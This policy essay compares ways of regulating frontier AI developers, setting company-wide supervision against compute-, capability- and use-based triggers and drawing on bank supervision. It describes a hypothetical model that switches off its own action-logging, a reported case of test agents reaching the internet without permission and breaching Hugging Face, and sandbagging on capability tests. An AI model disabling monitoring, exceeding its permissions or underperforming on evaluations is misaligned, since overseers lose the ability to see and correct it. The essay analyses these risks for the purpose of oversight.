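# Regulating frontier AI developers through their business processes and information flows

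## What does it mean to regulate an AI company's processes and information flows?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Few companies do this because it costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten, and a 2026 policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI covers only "a handful" of developers.

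Some scholars and policymakers want governments to oversee frontier AI developers roughly as they oversee large banks. Officials would examine how a company assesses risk, makes decisions and shares information internally, and they could act on what they found. Much of their work would concern business processes and information flows. A business process is a repeated way of doing something inside a company, such as vetting new staff, testing a model for dangerous abilities or approving a release. An information flow is the path by which a fact, such as a test result or an incident, reaches managers, the board, a regulator or the public.

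The harms at issue are very large. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives four examples of abilities that could make a model dangerous enough to regulate: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, has a similar list but adds radiological and nuclear hazards, drops disinformation, and sets aside job losses and copyright. The likelihood of these harms is still disputed. Scientists advising the United Nations found in 2026 that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, according to the news outlet Rudaw. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat the uncertainty as a reason to regulate companies' processes and information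 flows, arguing that the chief task of a frontier AI regime may, for now, be to help the public and policymakers find out how large the risks are.

### Supervision and the alternatives

This style of oversight is usually called supervision. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines it by two elements, information-gathering powers and discretion. The powers let officials see non-public information without first opening an investigation, by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at any level. Discretion is officials' freedom to decide, within legal limits, what to examine and how to respond. A supervisor who dislikes what she finds might offer informal advice, require a change in practice, delay a launch or begin formal enforcement. The two elements go together in practice, because a supervisor who can request almost any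 document has to choose which ones to request.

The practice developed in banking. Sam Woods (2026), in *Clinical supervision*, a lecture from the end of his term as head of the UK's bank regulator, contrasts bank supervision with ordinary regulation, in which the state writes rules and sends people to check that firms obey them. Food standards and workplace safety mostly work like that. Bank supervisors watch firms more closely and continuously, and also rely on the bank's own managers and systems to catch problems that a few officials would miss. The scholars Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe the result as shared risk management, in which the bank does the frontline work and the government keeps control of the remaining risk. Under the same approach, an AI developer would run its own tests and make the first decision about what they mean.

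Governments also have other tools for dealing with dangerous AI models. The simplest is a fixed rule with a penalty for breaking it. Companies benefit because they can read the rule and know what it requires. But lawmakers have to know in advance what to require, and companies are penalized only after they break the rule. Wills expects rigid rules for frontier AI to go out of date quickly.

When regulators approve individual products, they judge each one before it is sold. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a medicine until a regulator has reviewed the tests. This suits products whose risks change little after sale. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a medicine it has already shipped more dangerous, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. They think AI resembles the bank, because a widely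 used model constantly faces new attacks and needs continuous monitoring.

Under liability, courts make a company pay for the harm it causes. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have partly relied on this approach by letting the attorney general seek damages from developers whose breach of their duties led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Liability doesn't require officials to understand the technology beforehand. But compensation comes after the disaster, and Wills doubts that ordinary liability can deal with society-wide harms, such as the use of a model to develop weapons.

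Supervision does not replace all of this. Wills's version starts with a statute that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Woods, who has more practical experience of supervisory discretion than most, still calls clear rules essential. Without them, a bank could reasonably complain that it cannot know what officials expect, and two supervisors might treat the same conduct differently. Wills accepts that discretion has drawbacks. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the article his essay summarises, argues for supervision only where no other approach can meet the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much latitude, and supervision could actually work. It concludes that frontier AI meets this test. The first condition is the most demanding because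 it requires comparing supervision with every alternative.

### Where the proposal came from

In 2023 Anderljung and 23 colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called for regulators to have "visibility" into AI development. They argued that an agency that does not understand an industry will focus on the wrong things. They said regulators could get the information they need through voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. They also discussed penalties and licences, but warned against rushing into either while testing standards were so immature.

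In 2025, Wills proposed that officials should be able to use the information to supervise companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan, also in 2025, proposed that a law should select the companies it covers by a feature of the company, such as annual research spending, because they think the computing power used for a single model is a poor guide to risk. They left open how strict the duties should be. The AI industry took up the comparison with finance in 2026. Mark Thomas (2026) recounts that in April he proposed a private rule-making body under federal oversight, modelled on the one for US securities brokers, and that Google and then Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed similar plans within about three months.

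### How a warning travels through a company

Officials would look at situations like this hypothetical one. A developer has finished training a new model and wants its own engineers to use it to write and check code before any customer sees it. A developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before or without public release, is called internal deployment. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that such use blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it.

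Suppose a researcher gives a model 200 coding tasks in a closed test environment. In four of them, the model switches off the tool that records its actions, finishes the task, and switches the tool back on. Ideally, her report of this reaches the safety team, then the executive who approves internal deployment, then the board, and finally an outside authority. At every step, it can be lost, delayed or understated.

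A researcher who sees four odd runs out of 200 may assume the test is faulty, fix the setup, run it again and keep only the clean result, so nobody else learns of the odd runs. A regulator could require the company to retain every run, including discarded ones, and to define in writing which results a researcher must report. Anderljung and colleagues suggested registers of safety incidents as a possible condition of a licence. Whistleblower protection also matters, because a manager may tell the researcher to drop a result she does report.

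Suppose an employee reports a serious result to a safety team of three people, who already have forty reports to review. The engineers are due to get the model on Monday, so the team's analysis will come too late to inform the decision to release it to them, even though nobody has suppressed the report. An official could require the company to review serious results by a deadline and to delay deployment until the review is finished. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that the pay and promotion of anyone who challenges a decision should not depend on its going ahead.

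The next danger is that a summary can be accurate and still mislead. The team writes a four-page analysis, a project manager condenses it for the launch memo, and the executive reads that testing found "rare logging irregularities, under investigation". The regulator might require the company to attach the original analysis to the memo, and the executive to answer it in writing before approving anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record, made before anyone acts on the decision, of who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop and undo the step. The record would name the executive and show whether she overrode a warning.

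Suppose an AI company's board meets four times a year, and its papers summarise a test result about a model as an amber risk. By the time the directors ask about it, the model could have been writing the company's code for ten weeks, possibly including the code of the monitoring tools. A regulator could require companies to tell directors about any result above a set threshold without waiting for the next meeting. It could also give the head of safety a right to speak to directors without executives present.

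The last step is reporting to an outside authority, and the law itself may be the obstacle. The company's lawyers might conclude that the duty to report incidents does not cover a model that nobody outside the company has used. In a close parallel, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and an internal research model was mainly responsible. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving the riskiest models, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the duty begins only when a company places the model on the market, which OpenAI never did with this one. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* raises similar doubts about two other incidents. OpenAI did not report one of them, and has not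 said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the other, a breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks unclear law may partly explain this. A clearer duty would explicitly cover internal models and let companies report in confidence.

Information also has to flow in the opposite direction, so that a board's decision to withdraw a model reaches the staff who must carry it out. If the board orders the withdrawal on a Saturday, someone has to know how to remove the model from every tool the engineers have connected to it.

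### Whether a process exists, whether people follow it, and whether it is adequate

An official reviewing how the company handled those four runs can ask whether the company has a process for escalating such results, whether people followed it, and whether it is adequate, meaning that it would deal with the danger if everyone followed it. The official can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

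A regulator can check whether a process exists by looking for a document, such as a written policy on escalating test results, and a law can order the company to publish it. This requirement is easy to check but also easy to satisfy, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues do not accept a description of a procedure as an answer. They ask for a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that has been used or tested under independent observation. A company that has neither used nor tested that power should say so openly.

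To learn whether people follow the policy, the official has to compare it with what they did. She might draw a sample of test runs and check how many should have reached the safety team, how many did, and how many hours that took. Written records alone can mislead her. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that an objection may be added to the file only after the decision, so that the record shows dissent that could no longer have changed anything. So she also needs reliable timestamps, and she probably needs to talk to the researcher.

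It is harder to judge whether a policy is adequate. The company's policy might require staff to escalate a result only if the behaviour appears in at least five per cent of runs. The researcher saw it in two per cent, so everyone could follow the policy without any warning being raised. Whether five per cent is the wrong threshold depends on how dangerous it is for a model to switch off its own monitoring, and there is no agreed scale for that. A drill can establish whether the company can shut the model down within an hour, but not which results should trigger the shutdown.

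Bank supervisors have long worked with the same gap. Tarullo (2026), a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, observes that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should aim to make banks. The goal cannot be perfect safety, because banks that took no risk would hardly lend, so supervisors have used considerable discretion in deciding which practices to curtail. As a result, according to Tarullo, almost any bank failure can look like a failure of supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge a company's decision by whether it disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered the warning, regardless of the outcome. That is fairer to people who made a reasonable choice and had bad luck, but someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable.

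An official therefore needs different powers to answer each question. A disclosure law is enough to establish that a process exists. Checking whether people follow it requires access to non-public records, though an independent auditor could have that access instead of a government official. Judging whether the process is adequate requires discretion, at least until someone writes a standard good enough to turn into a rule. The need to judge adequacy is the main reason to want supervision in Wills's full sense, but it is also where an official's mistakes would do the most damage.

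The weeks before the Hugging Face breach show why it helps to ask these questions separately. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a team inside OpenAI noticed around the end of May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. The June 27 alert did reach people who could have halted the test. If they broke a company rule on when to halt, the remedy is training or discipline. If they applied the rule correctly, OpenAI needed a different rule, and an inspector who checked only for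 compliance would have found nothing wrong.

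## Why regulate the company instead of its models or their uses?

A law that covers only marketed models can miss an internal one, such as the model behind the Hugging Face breach. Every regulation has a trigger, the condition that brings a company, model or use under it, and lawmakers have mostly chosen between two kinds. Model-based regulation applies because of a feature of an AI model, usually the computing power used to train it. Use-based regulation applies because of what somebody does with an AI system, such as screening job applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the trigger to be a feature of the company instead, an approach called entity-based regulation. They argue for it mostly by showing what goes wrong with the other two, though they accept that both have some role.

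### The trouble with counting operations

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a model-based law is SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26, and most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to pick out the generation after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it tracks danger badly, though they don't object to proxies in general, since laws often use them.

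In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, and a rough calculation supports them. Microsoft researchers, perhaps inadvertently, published a figure of about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for o1-mini. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, approximates the training compute of many language models as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, puts the training text of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. These figures give 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The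 extra training that taught o1-mini to reason would have had to use ten times that much compute for the bill to cover the model.

Models like o1 also do better when they get more computing power for each answer, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't measure. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that can reason for longer or try many answers. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that many of these techniques plateau, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computing power might waste most of it.

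Even the total compute used to train a model is hard to define. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, once used about 99 per cent of it. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20 per cent. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, repeat work after a run crashes, or try new techniques that fail. The European Commission has since answered several such questions. A developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count failed experiments whose results it discards, or the training of a larger model whose abilities it distils into a smaller one. The Commission allows a developer's estimate to be off by up to 30 per cent.

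Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) would count differently. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's research service, they see generating synthetic data as closer to building a dataset than to training. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on training and 4 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data. The Commission's method counts both, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which puts the model above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The model would fall below it if only training counted. Both methods are defensible, so Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that several US states could adopt the same number and still disagree about which models it covers.

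A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- or five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A regulator with few experts would then have to oversee many models that are no longer at the frontier, while small, capable models would still fall below the threshold. SB 1047's sponsors tried to reduce this problem by covering only models that also cost at least $100 million to train.

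Some researchers still defend compute thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that they burden few companies, because only a few can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Erben and colleagues add that a developer can estimate its training compute before training starts and that a cloud provider could check the estimate without seeing the model. In practice, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds, governments rely on what developers report. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would exclude the computing power used to run a model, which they regard as a matter for the deployer. This division works poorly for internal deployment, where the developer and the deployer are the same company.

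The two camps disagree less than they seem to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested around the time of his veto, concludes that training compute may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely. Ansari reaches much the same conclusion.

### Dangers that no single model contains

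Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules about models would miss some serious failures even if everyone agreed how to count. A company might guard a powerful training method so carelessly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures. A legislature could try to regulate dangerous secrets directly, but it would have to describe them in the statute, which could help someone steal them.

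Many small models working together pose another problem. Developers increasingly divide a hard task among dozens or hundreds of agents, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that many small models are safer than one large model. Yet the usual method counts each model's training compute separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends this approach in its brief *Measuring Training Compute*, even when separately trained models form a single system. Caputo likewise notes that the EU's AI Act covers "models" rather than "systems".

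The third kind of risk comes from combining an internal model with the company's other resources. If a developer used a powerful model to trade on financial markets, the danger would depend partly on the trading strategy, the staff and the other software involved. Another developer might have a highly capable autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each could pass its own review, but connecting them could still create a serious risk.

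All three cases are arguments for imposing duties on the whole company, but they are less useful for deciding which companies a law should cover. A law could cover a company because of a model it develops and then regulate how that company vets its staff.

### Why not wait for a dangerous ability?

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law that dropped the proxies and covered any model found to be dangerous would backfire. Of two developers with equally capable models, one might spend months testing whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, find that it can, and come under the law, while the other runs no such test and stays exempt. The law would give every developer a reason not to test, at a time when the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. A developer could also train or prompt its model to do badly on the test, a practice known as sandbagging that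 Erben and colleagues describe.

The law could also start to apply only after it was most needed, because a tendency to deceive might emerge during training, when it is hardest to detect.

Outside testers would weaken developers' incentive to avoid testing their own models. Bommasani and colleagues consider test results a promising trigger, and note that outsiders may be able to reproduce them. But the testers would need another trigger to decide whose models to examine. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow, in a footnote, that a law might reasonably cover any developer whose model *clearly* shows a highly dangerous ability, but they urge caution because experts still disagree about what would count as evidence.

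### Job adverts and the Texas bill

Supporters of use-based regulation want developers to be free to experiment and the law to apply when someone uses a model in a risky way. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some of the worst risks don't fit this pattern. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to detect the problem, let alone fix it. It also makes little sense to hold users responsible for preventing a model from blackmailing them.

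Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect use-based rules to cost more than supporters think. Their example is HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until mid-March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking and insurance. That may be sensible for an insurer that uses software to rule on claims, but the bill's definition of a decision also included minor choices on the way to the final one. For example, when a company advertises a job on social media, an algorithm determines who sees the advert. They think the company might have needed an impact assessment just to post it, and conceivably another if it used a chatbot to help write the job description.

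The reading is strained in places. They illustrate it with a small business, although they say the bill exempted small businesses that merely use AI, and they concede that judges might have rejected such results as absurd. A narrower definition of "decision" would remove much of the problem, so HB 1709 is better evidence against one way of drafting use-based rules than against the whole approach. But the underlying mismatch extends beyond Texas. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that policymakers designed many of their tools for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applicants, and that some of the assumptions behind those tools fail for systems that generate text and images. The objection about deception during training is stronger, because redrafting HB 1709 would not answer it.

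### A trigger of a billion dollars a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on qualifying AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Qualifying work is on advanced models that are trained on extensive and varied data and intended to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computing power.

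Once a law covers a company, officials no longer need to decide when a model counts as new. Developers constantly retrain, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report for each new model must define "new". The Frontier Model Forum proposes reporting only the best variant of each underlying model in a set period, such as six months. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running. Between those reports, it would also report any big decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whatever it called the result.

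They expect a spending trigger to need revision much less often than a compute threshold, but figures from Erben and colleagues leave some room for doubt. If training compute grows four- or five-fold a year while the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35, spending on the largest training runs grows roughly three-fold a year. A billion dollars may therefore not remain a frontier budget for long, although training runs are only part of research spending. A spending trigger would at least be easier to revise, since a legislator without technical training can follow what companies spend.

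A hybrid law could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, or at a computing cost of at least $100 million. It would then place duties on the whole company, such as protecting its secrets and watching for insider threats. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, although it brings back the problems of counting.

### Three developers

Three hypothetical developers show what difference the trigger makes. The first is a laboratory with 5,000 staff that spends $6 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and has trained a model using 4 × 10^26 operations.

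The second is a newcomer with 150 staff and a research budget of $120 million. It used only 6 × 10^24 operations, yet its model is nearly as good as the laboratory's at breaking into computer systems.

The third is a retailer with 200,000 staff. It spends $3 billion a year on AI, but most of that goes to warehouse robots and product recommendations. Only $200 million goes to a general-purpose model, which took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The retailer uses it to answer customers' questions and sort job applications.

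| Trigger | Large laboratory | Cheap newcomer | Big retailer | Reach of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model above 10^26 operations | Yes | No | No | That model |
| A model above 10^25 operations | Yes | No | Yes | That model |
| Tests reveal a dangerous ability | If someone runs them | If someone runs them | Probably not | That model |
| Use in hiring | Only if customers use it that way | Only if customers use it that way | Yes | That use |
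| More than 10,000 staff | No | No | Yes | Whole company |
| More than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research | Yes | No | No | Whole company |
| Hybrid: at least one model above 10^26 operations | Yes | No | No | Whole company |

The billion-dollar trigger selects the same company as SB 1047's original threshold, but the scope of the law determines what officials can examine. They could ask how the laboratory tested its model under a law confined to the model, while a company-wide law or the hybrid would also let them ask who has access to the laboratory's training methods and what its engineers have connected to its internal models. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore make a stronger case for company-wide duties than for any particular way of choosing the company.

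Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic triggers based on features of the developer. Headcount, for example, could miss Anthropic and OpenAI, which are small by the standards of big business, and catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The table supports their point about headcount. But the sample law counts only spending on general-purpose AI research, so it doesn't cover the retailer. If it counted all AI spending, the retailer's warehouse robots would bring it under the law. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof. This warning is harder to answer, because the billion-dollar trigger doesn't cover the newcomer in the example at all.

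### Splitting the company to stay under the line

A developer might try to avoid regulation by dividing its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends a billion dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that existing law already deals with similar evasion. Labour law has a test for when to treat related firms as one employer, and banking regulation has tests for whether several companies are under common control. Few companies are near the frontier, so an attempt to split one up on paper would be obvious.

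This is a good answer, and developers could game compute thresholds in similar ways. Toner and Fist, drawing on expert workshops in 2023, compare these thresholds to the US rule that financial institutions report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to break large transactions into smaller ones. Relabelling spending would be harder to spot than this kind of splitting. A company that spends $1.1 billion could decide that some of its research is really product engineering. Erben and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to measure even the cost of training one model, since it is unclear whether to include salaries and experiments. This ambiguity matters for companies near the threshold, but a laboratory that spends $6 billion could not relabel enough of its spending to fall below it.

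### Dangerous models behind the frontier

The newcomer is the more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, but they maintain that it would still be necessary because the most advanced models would pose their own risks, such as more sophisticated deception. They say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. If a manageable number of companies made the dangerous ones, a second entity-based regime might cover them. If dangerous models were everywhere, governments might try to restrict who could possess or use them, but this would limit personal liberty to some degree and might not work unless other countries did the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

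Some of the disagreement comes from the word "frontier". As Toner and Fist explain, it can mean the most advanced models at a given time, or every model above a certain level of risk. Under the first meaning, a model stops being frontier once better ones appear, even if it is as dangerous as before. Under the second, the law covers a growing number of models that are far from the state of the art. Toner and Fist prefer the first because they want governments to see what is coming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan have a similar aim. A spending trigger suits that aim well but is much less suited to stopping every model that could help someone build a weapon.

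By 2026 the difference mattered more. Ansari describes how small models that run on consumer hardware are gaining abilities that once needed a large data centre. Some of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and retrain them to remove their built-in safeguards, and no cloud provider is in a position to intervene. Ansari is criticising compute thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026) observes that a training threshold works only if the models below it are not dangerous, and the same is true of the billion-dollar trigger.

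An entity-based law could still govern a large laboratory's decision to release a model's weights. To cover the newcomer, it would need another basis for coverage, such as a power to designate a developer on evidence of danger. The EU's AI Act includes a similar power for models. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to candidates. Such a power depends on someone outside the company testing the model and finding the danger. If the newcomer had published the weights, thousands of people could easily have downloaded them by then.

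## How do supervisors oversee a large bank from the inside?

Bank supervisors have long experience of overseeing companies from the inside, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has described its methods in unusual detail. It oversees the eight largest and most complex American banking groups, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. They held $16.7 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*.

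*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) describes the work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, based on interviews with supervisors there in 2014 and internal records of staff, hours and decisions. The best guide to more recent practice is the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (April 2025), the internal rulebook for supervising the eight groups. Staff are updating it to reflect newer instructions to examiners, according to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Manuals*. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, April 2026) sets out those instructions, which the Federal Reserve updated again in September.

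In the US, the Federal Reserve oversees a banking group's parent company, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) usually oversees the bank within the group that takes deposits and makes loans. A 1999 law requires Federal Reserve examiners to rely on the OCC's examinations as far as possible. Guynn and Williams add that preferring different methods does not justify repeating an examination. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the large banks.

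### A team for each bank

The New York Fed gave each of the largest firms its own supervisory team. In 2014 a team had the equivalent of 9 to 21 full-time staff, with an average of 13, and worked with about nine specialists in particular risks, for a total of about 22 people per firm. Some accounts put the teams at 15 to 20, between the average of 13 and the total of 22. At a bank with 200,000 employees, 22 supervisors would mean one for every 9,000 employees. Newer figures are less complete. Under the current manual, each team has a lead, usually two deputies, and other members, while separate groups examine capital, liquidity and other subjects across all eight banks.

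For about a decade until shortly before 2014, these teams spent about 90 per cent of their hours in offices inside the banks. That share then fell to about 55 per cent as the New York Fed moved them back to its own offices. By then, supervisors could read a bank's internal reports remotely. Eisenbach and colleagues say the move was also meant to help them share information and stay independent of the bank. The OCC has tended to keep examiners permanently at the largest banks, whereas UK supervisors have not.

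Bank examiners can do more of their work remotely than nuclear inspectors can, because a bank's loans and trades exist mainly as records that can be read from anywhere. Much of what can go wrong at a nuclear plant is physical, so a remote supervisor would depend on instruments and on the operator's word. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees US nuclear plants, stations resident inspectors at the plants, where they can hear that a pump is running badly and check the operator's log against what they heard. A bank examiner who works remotely may miss informal remarks by the bank's staff, but she can still read the bank's contracts.

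### A year at one bank

Suppose a bank with 200,000 employees lends hedge funds money to buy shares. It could lose heavily if a fund collapsed, so its risk managers limit how much it can risk on any one fund.

At the start of each year, the supervisory team writes a plan that lists the greatest risks the bank faces, given its businesses, strategy and finances, and proposes what to examine. A committee of senior Federal Reserve officials then considers the plans for all the banks together. Some of the work is compulsory. The rest covers areas that already worry supervisors, that have gone wrong at a similar bank, or that nobody has examined recently. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, the bank does not see the plan, and supervisors try to leave room in it for surprises.

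The team can request any report the bank produces. It receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures on the bank's performance, risks and internal controls, far more than anyone could study closely, so supervisors mostly look for changes. They are particularly interested in reports to senior managers and directors, because these show what the people making decisions knew. In March, an analyst notices from the daily figures that the bank has exceeded its limit for one hedge fund nine times in six weeks. Each time, a risk manager raised the limit for a few days. The monthly summary for directors lists no breaches, because it compares the bank's exposure with the raised limit.

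The analyst can ask about this. Supervisors hold regular meetings at most levels of a bank. The head of the supervisory team sees the chief executive and directors, business specialists see the managers of each business, and risk specialists see the bank's risk managers and internal auditors. Eisenbach and colleagues quote questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Team members often ask several people the same question, since inconsistent answers may point to a problem. In this case, the head of trading says the risk managers reviewed every increase thoroughly, but the risk manager who signed most of them says she had an hour each time and relied on the trading desk's figures.

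Such monitoring, together with administrative and other routine work, took up about 60 per cent of staff time on these firms in 2014. Monitoring rarely leads directly to a formal demand. According to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, findings and ratings generally come from examinations, so the team asks for permission to add one to the plan.

In an examination, supervisors look closely at one subject. The lead examiner writes a memo setting out the questions and who will answer them, and colleagues review it at least 50 days before the work starts. The bank gets at least 30 days to respond to a request for documents. Examiners then interview staff, read files and sometimes test individual transactions. They grade their findings as satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory, and a letter with the results must reach the bank within 60 days of the end of this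 work. If the work takes four weeks, about four and a half months can pass between the review of the memo and the letter. When a concern is urgent, senior officials can approve a narrower examination with three to five examiners and less paperwork.

The Federal Reserve also has rules to stop a warning from getting lost among its own staff. Each examiner writes a memo of conclusions, and nobody else may change its substance. The lead examiner can disagree, but only in a separate document. Another record tracks each proposed finding from the memo to the final letter and gives the reasons for any change. Unresolved disagreements go to more senior officials. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to keep a similar record of objections.

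Later in the year, the bank may take part in a horizontal review, in which supervisors examine the same issue at several banks at once. One team can visit every bank, which helps when the subject is new to supervisors, or separate teams can ask the same questions. Examiners reviewing hedge-fund lending might find that six banks recalculate their exposures every day and two do it weekly. An examiner who saw only one of those two might have thought weekly calculations were normal. Guynn and Williams now allow these reviews at the largest banks only when a senior official decides that the benefits exceed the costs. They also tell examiners to judge banks against supervisory expectations rather than the best practice in the group. The banks in the review receive the comparisons in confidence.

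The annual stress test also covers many banks. The Federal Reserve imagines a severe recession and estimates how much each bank would lose and how much capital it would have left to absorb further losses. Examiners also review how the largest banks plan their capital, according to the Federal Reserve's *Capital Program Operating Manual* (2026). When Eisenbach and colleagues were writing, the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's capital plan and so restrict its dividends. Since 2020, the stress test results have instead helped determine how much capital a bank must hold.

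At the end of the cycle, the team proposes ratings for the bank's capital, its liquidity (its ability to meet payments as they fall due), and its governance and controls. The hypothetical bank might do well on the first two but badly on the third because of how it handled its limits. Senior officials compare the proposed ratings across banks before approving them. The head of the team then presents the ratings to the bank's directors, who also receive a letter collecting the year's criticisms.

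A poor rating can make it harder for a bank to merge with another or open branches. The consequences depend partly on how the Federal Reserve defines a "well-managed" bank. When it changed that definition in January 2026, the share of large institutions that qualified rose.

### Three lines of defence

The supervisors in this example first asked how the bank had decided to raise its limits, rather than recalculating the risk of every hedge-fund loan, because the bank is responsible for managing risk on the front line.

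Banks commonly organise risk management into "three lines of defence". The first is the business units, such as the trading desk, which take risks to make money and are responsible for managing them. The second is risk managers independent of those units, who set limits, measure exposures and challenge the desk when it wants to exceed a limit. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the first two lines do their jobs. The auditors report to the board, so the managers they criticise cannot easily silence them.

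In the hypothetical bank, all three lines could look sound on paper even though the risk manager's approval added little protection, because she relied on the desk's own figures. The desk reported its exposures, she approved each increase, and an auditor could confirm that every approval was signed. An examiner has to find out where each line gets its information, as well as whether the line exists.

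Supervisors start with the bank's own controls partly because there are so few supervisors. Improving how the bank sets its risk limits also improves decisions that supervisors never see. If officials approved each loan, bankers might rely on that approval instead of their own judgement, while the bank's owners would still take the profits.

A bank can follow a respectable process and still take a terrible risk, so supervisors also look at some risks directly. The stress test estimates losses without relying on the bank's own assessment. Specialists analyse detailed data on the cash a bank expects to receive and pay out, and examiners from several agencies review large loans that three or more institutions share. Examiners may also check individual transactions when they suspect a control isn't working. UK supervisors can require a bank to have an outside expert investigate a problem, usually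 at the bank's expense, which gives supervisors more expertise without adding permanent staff.

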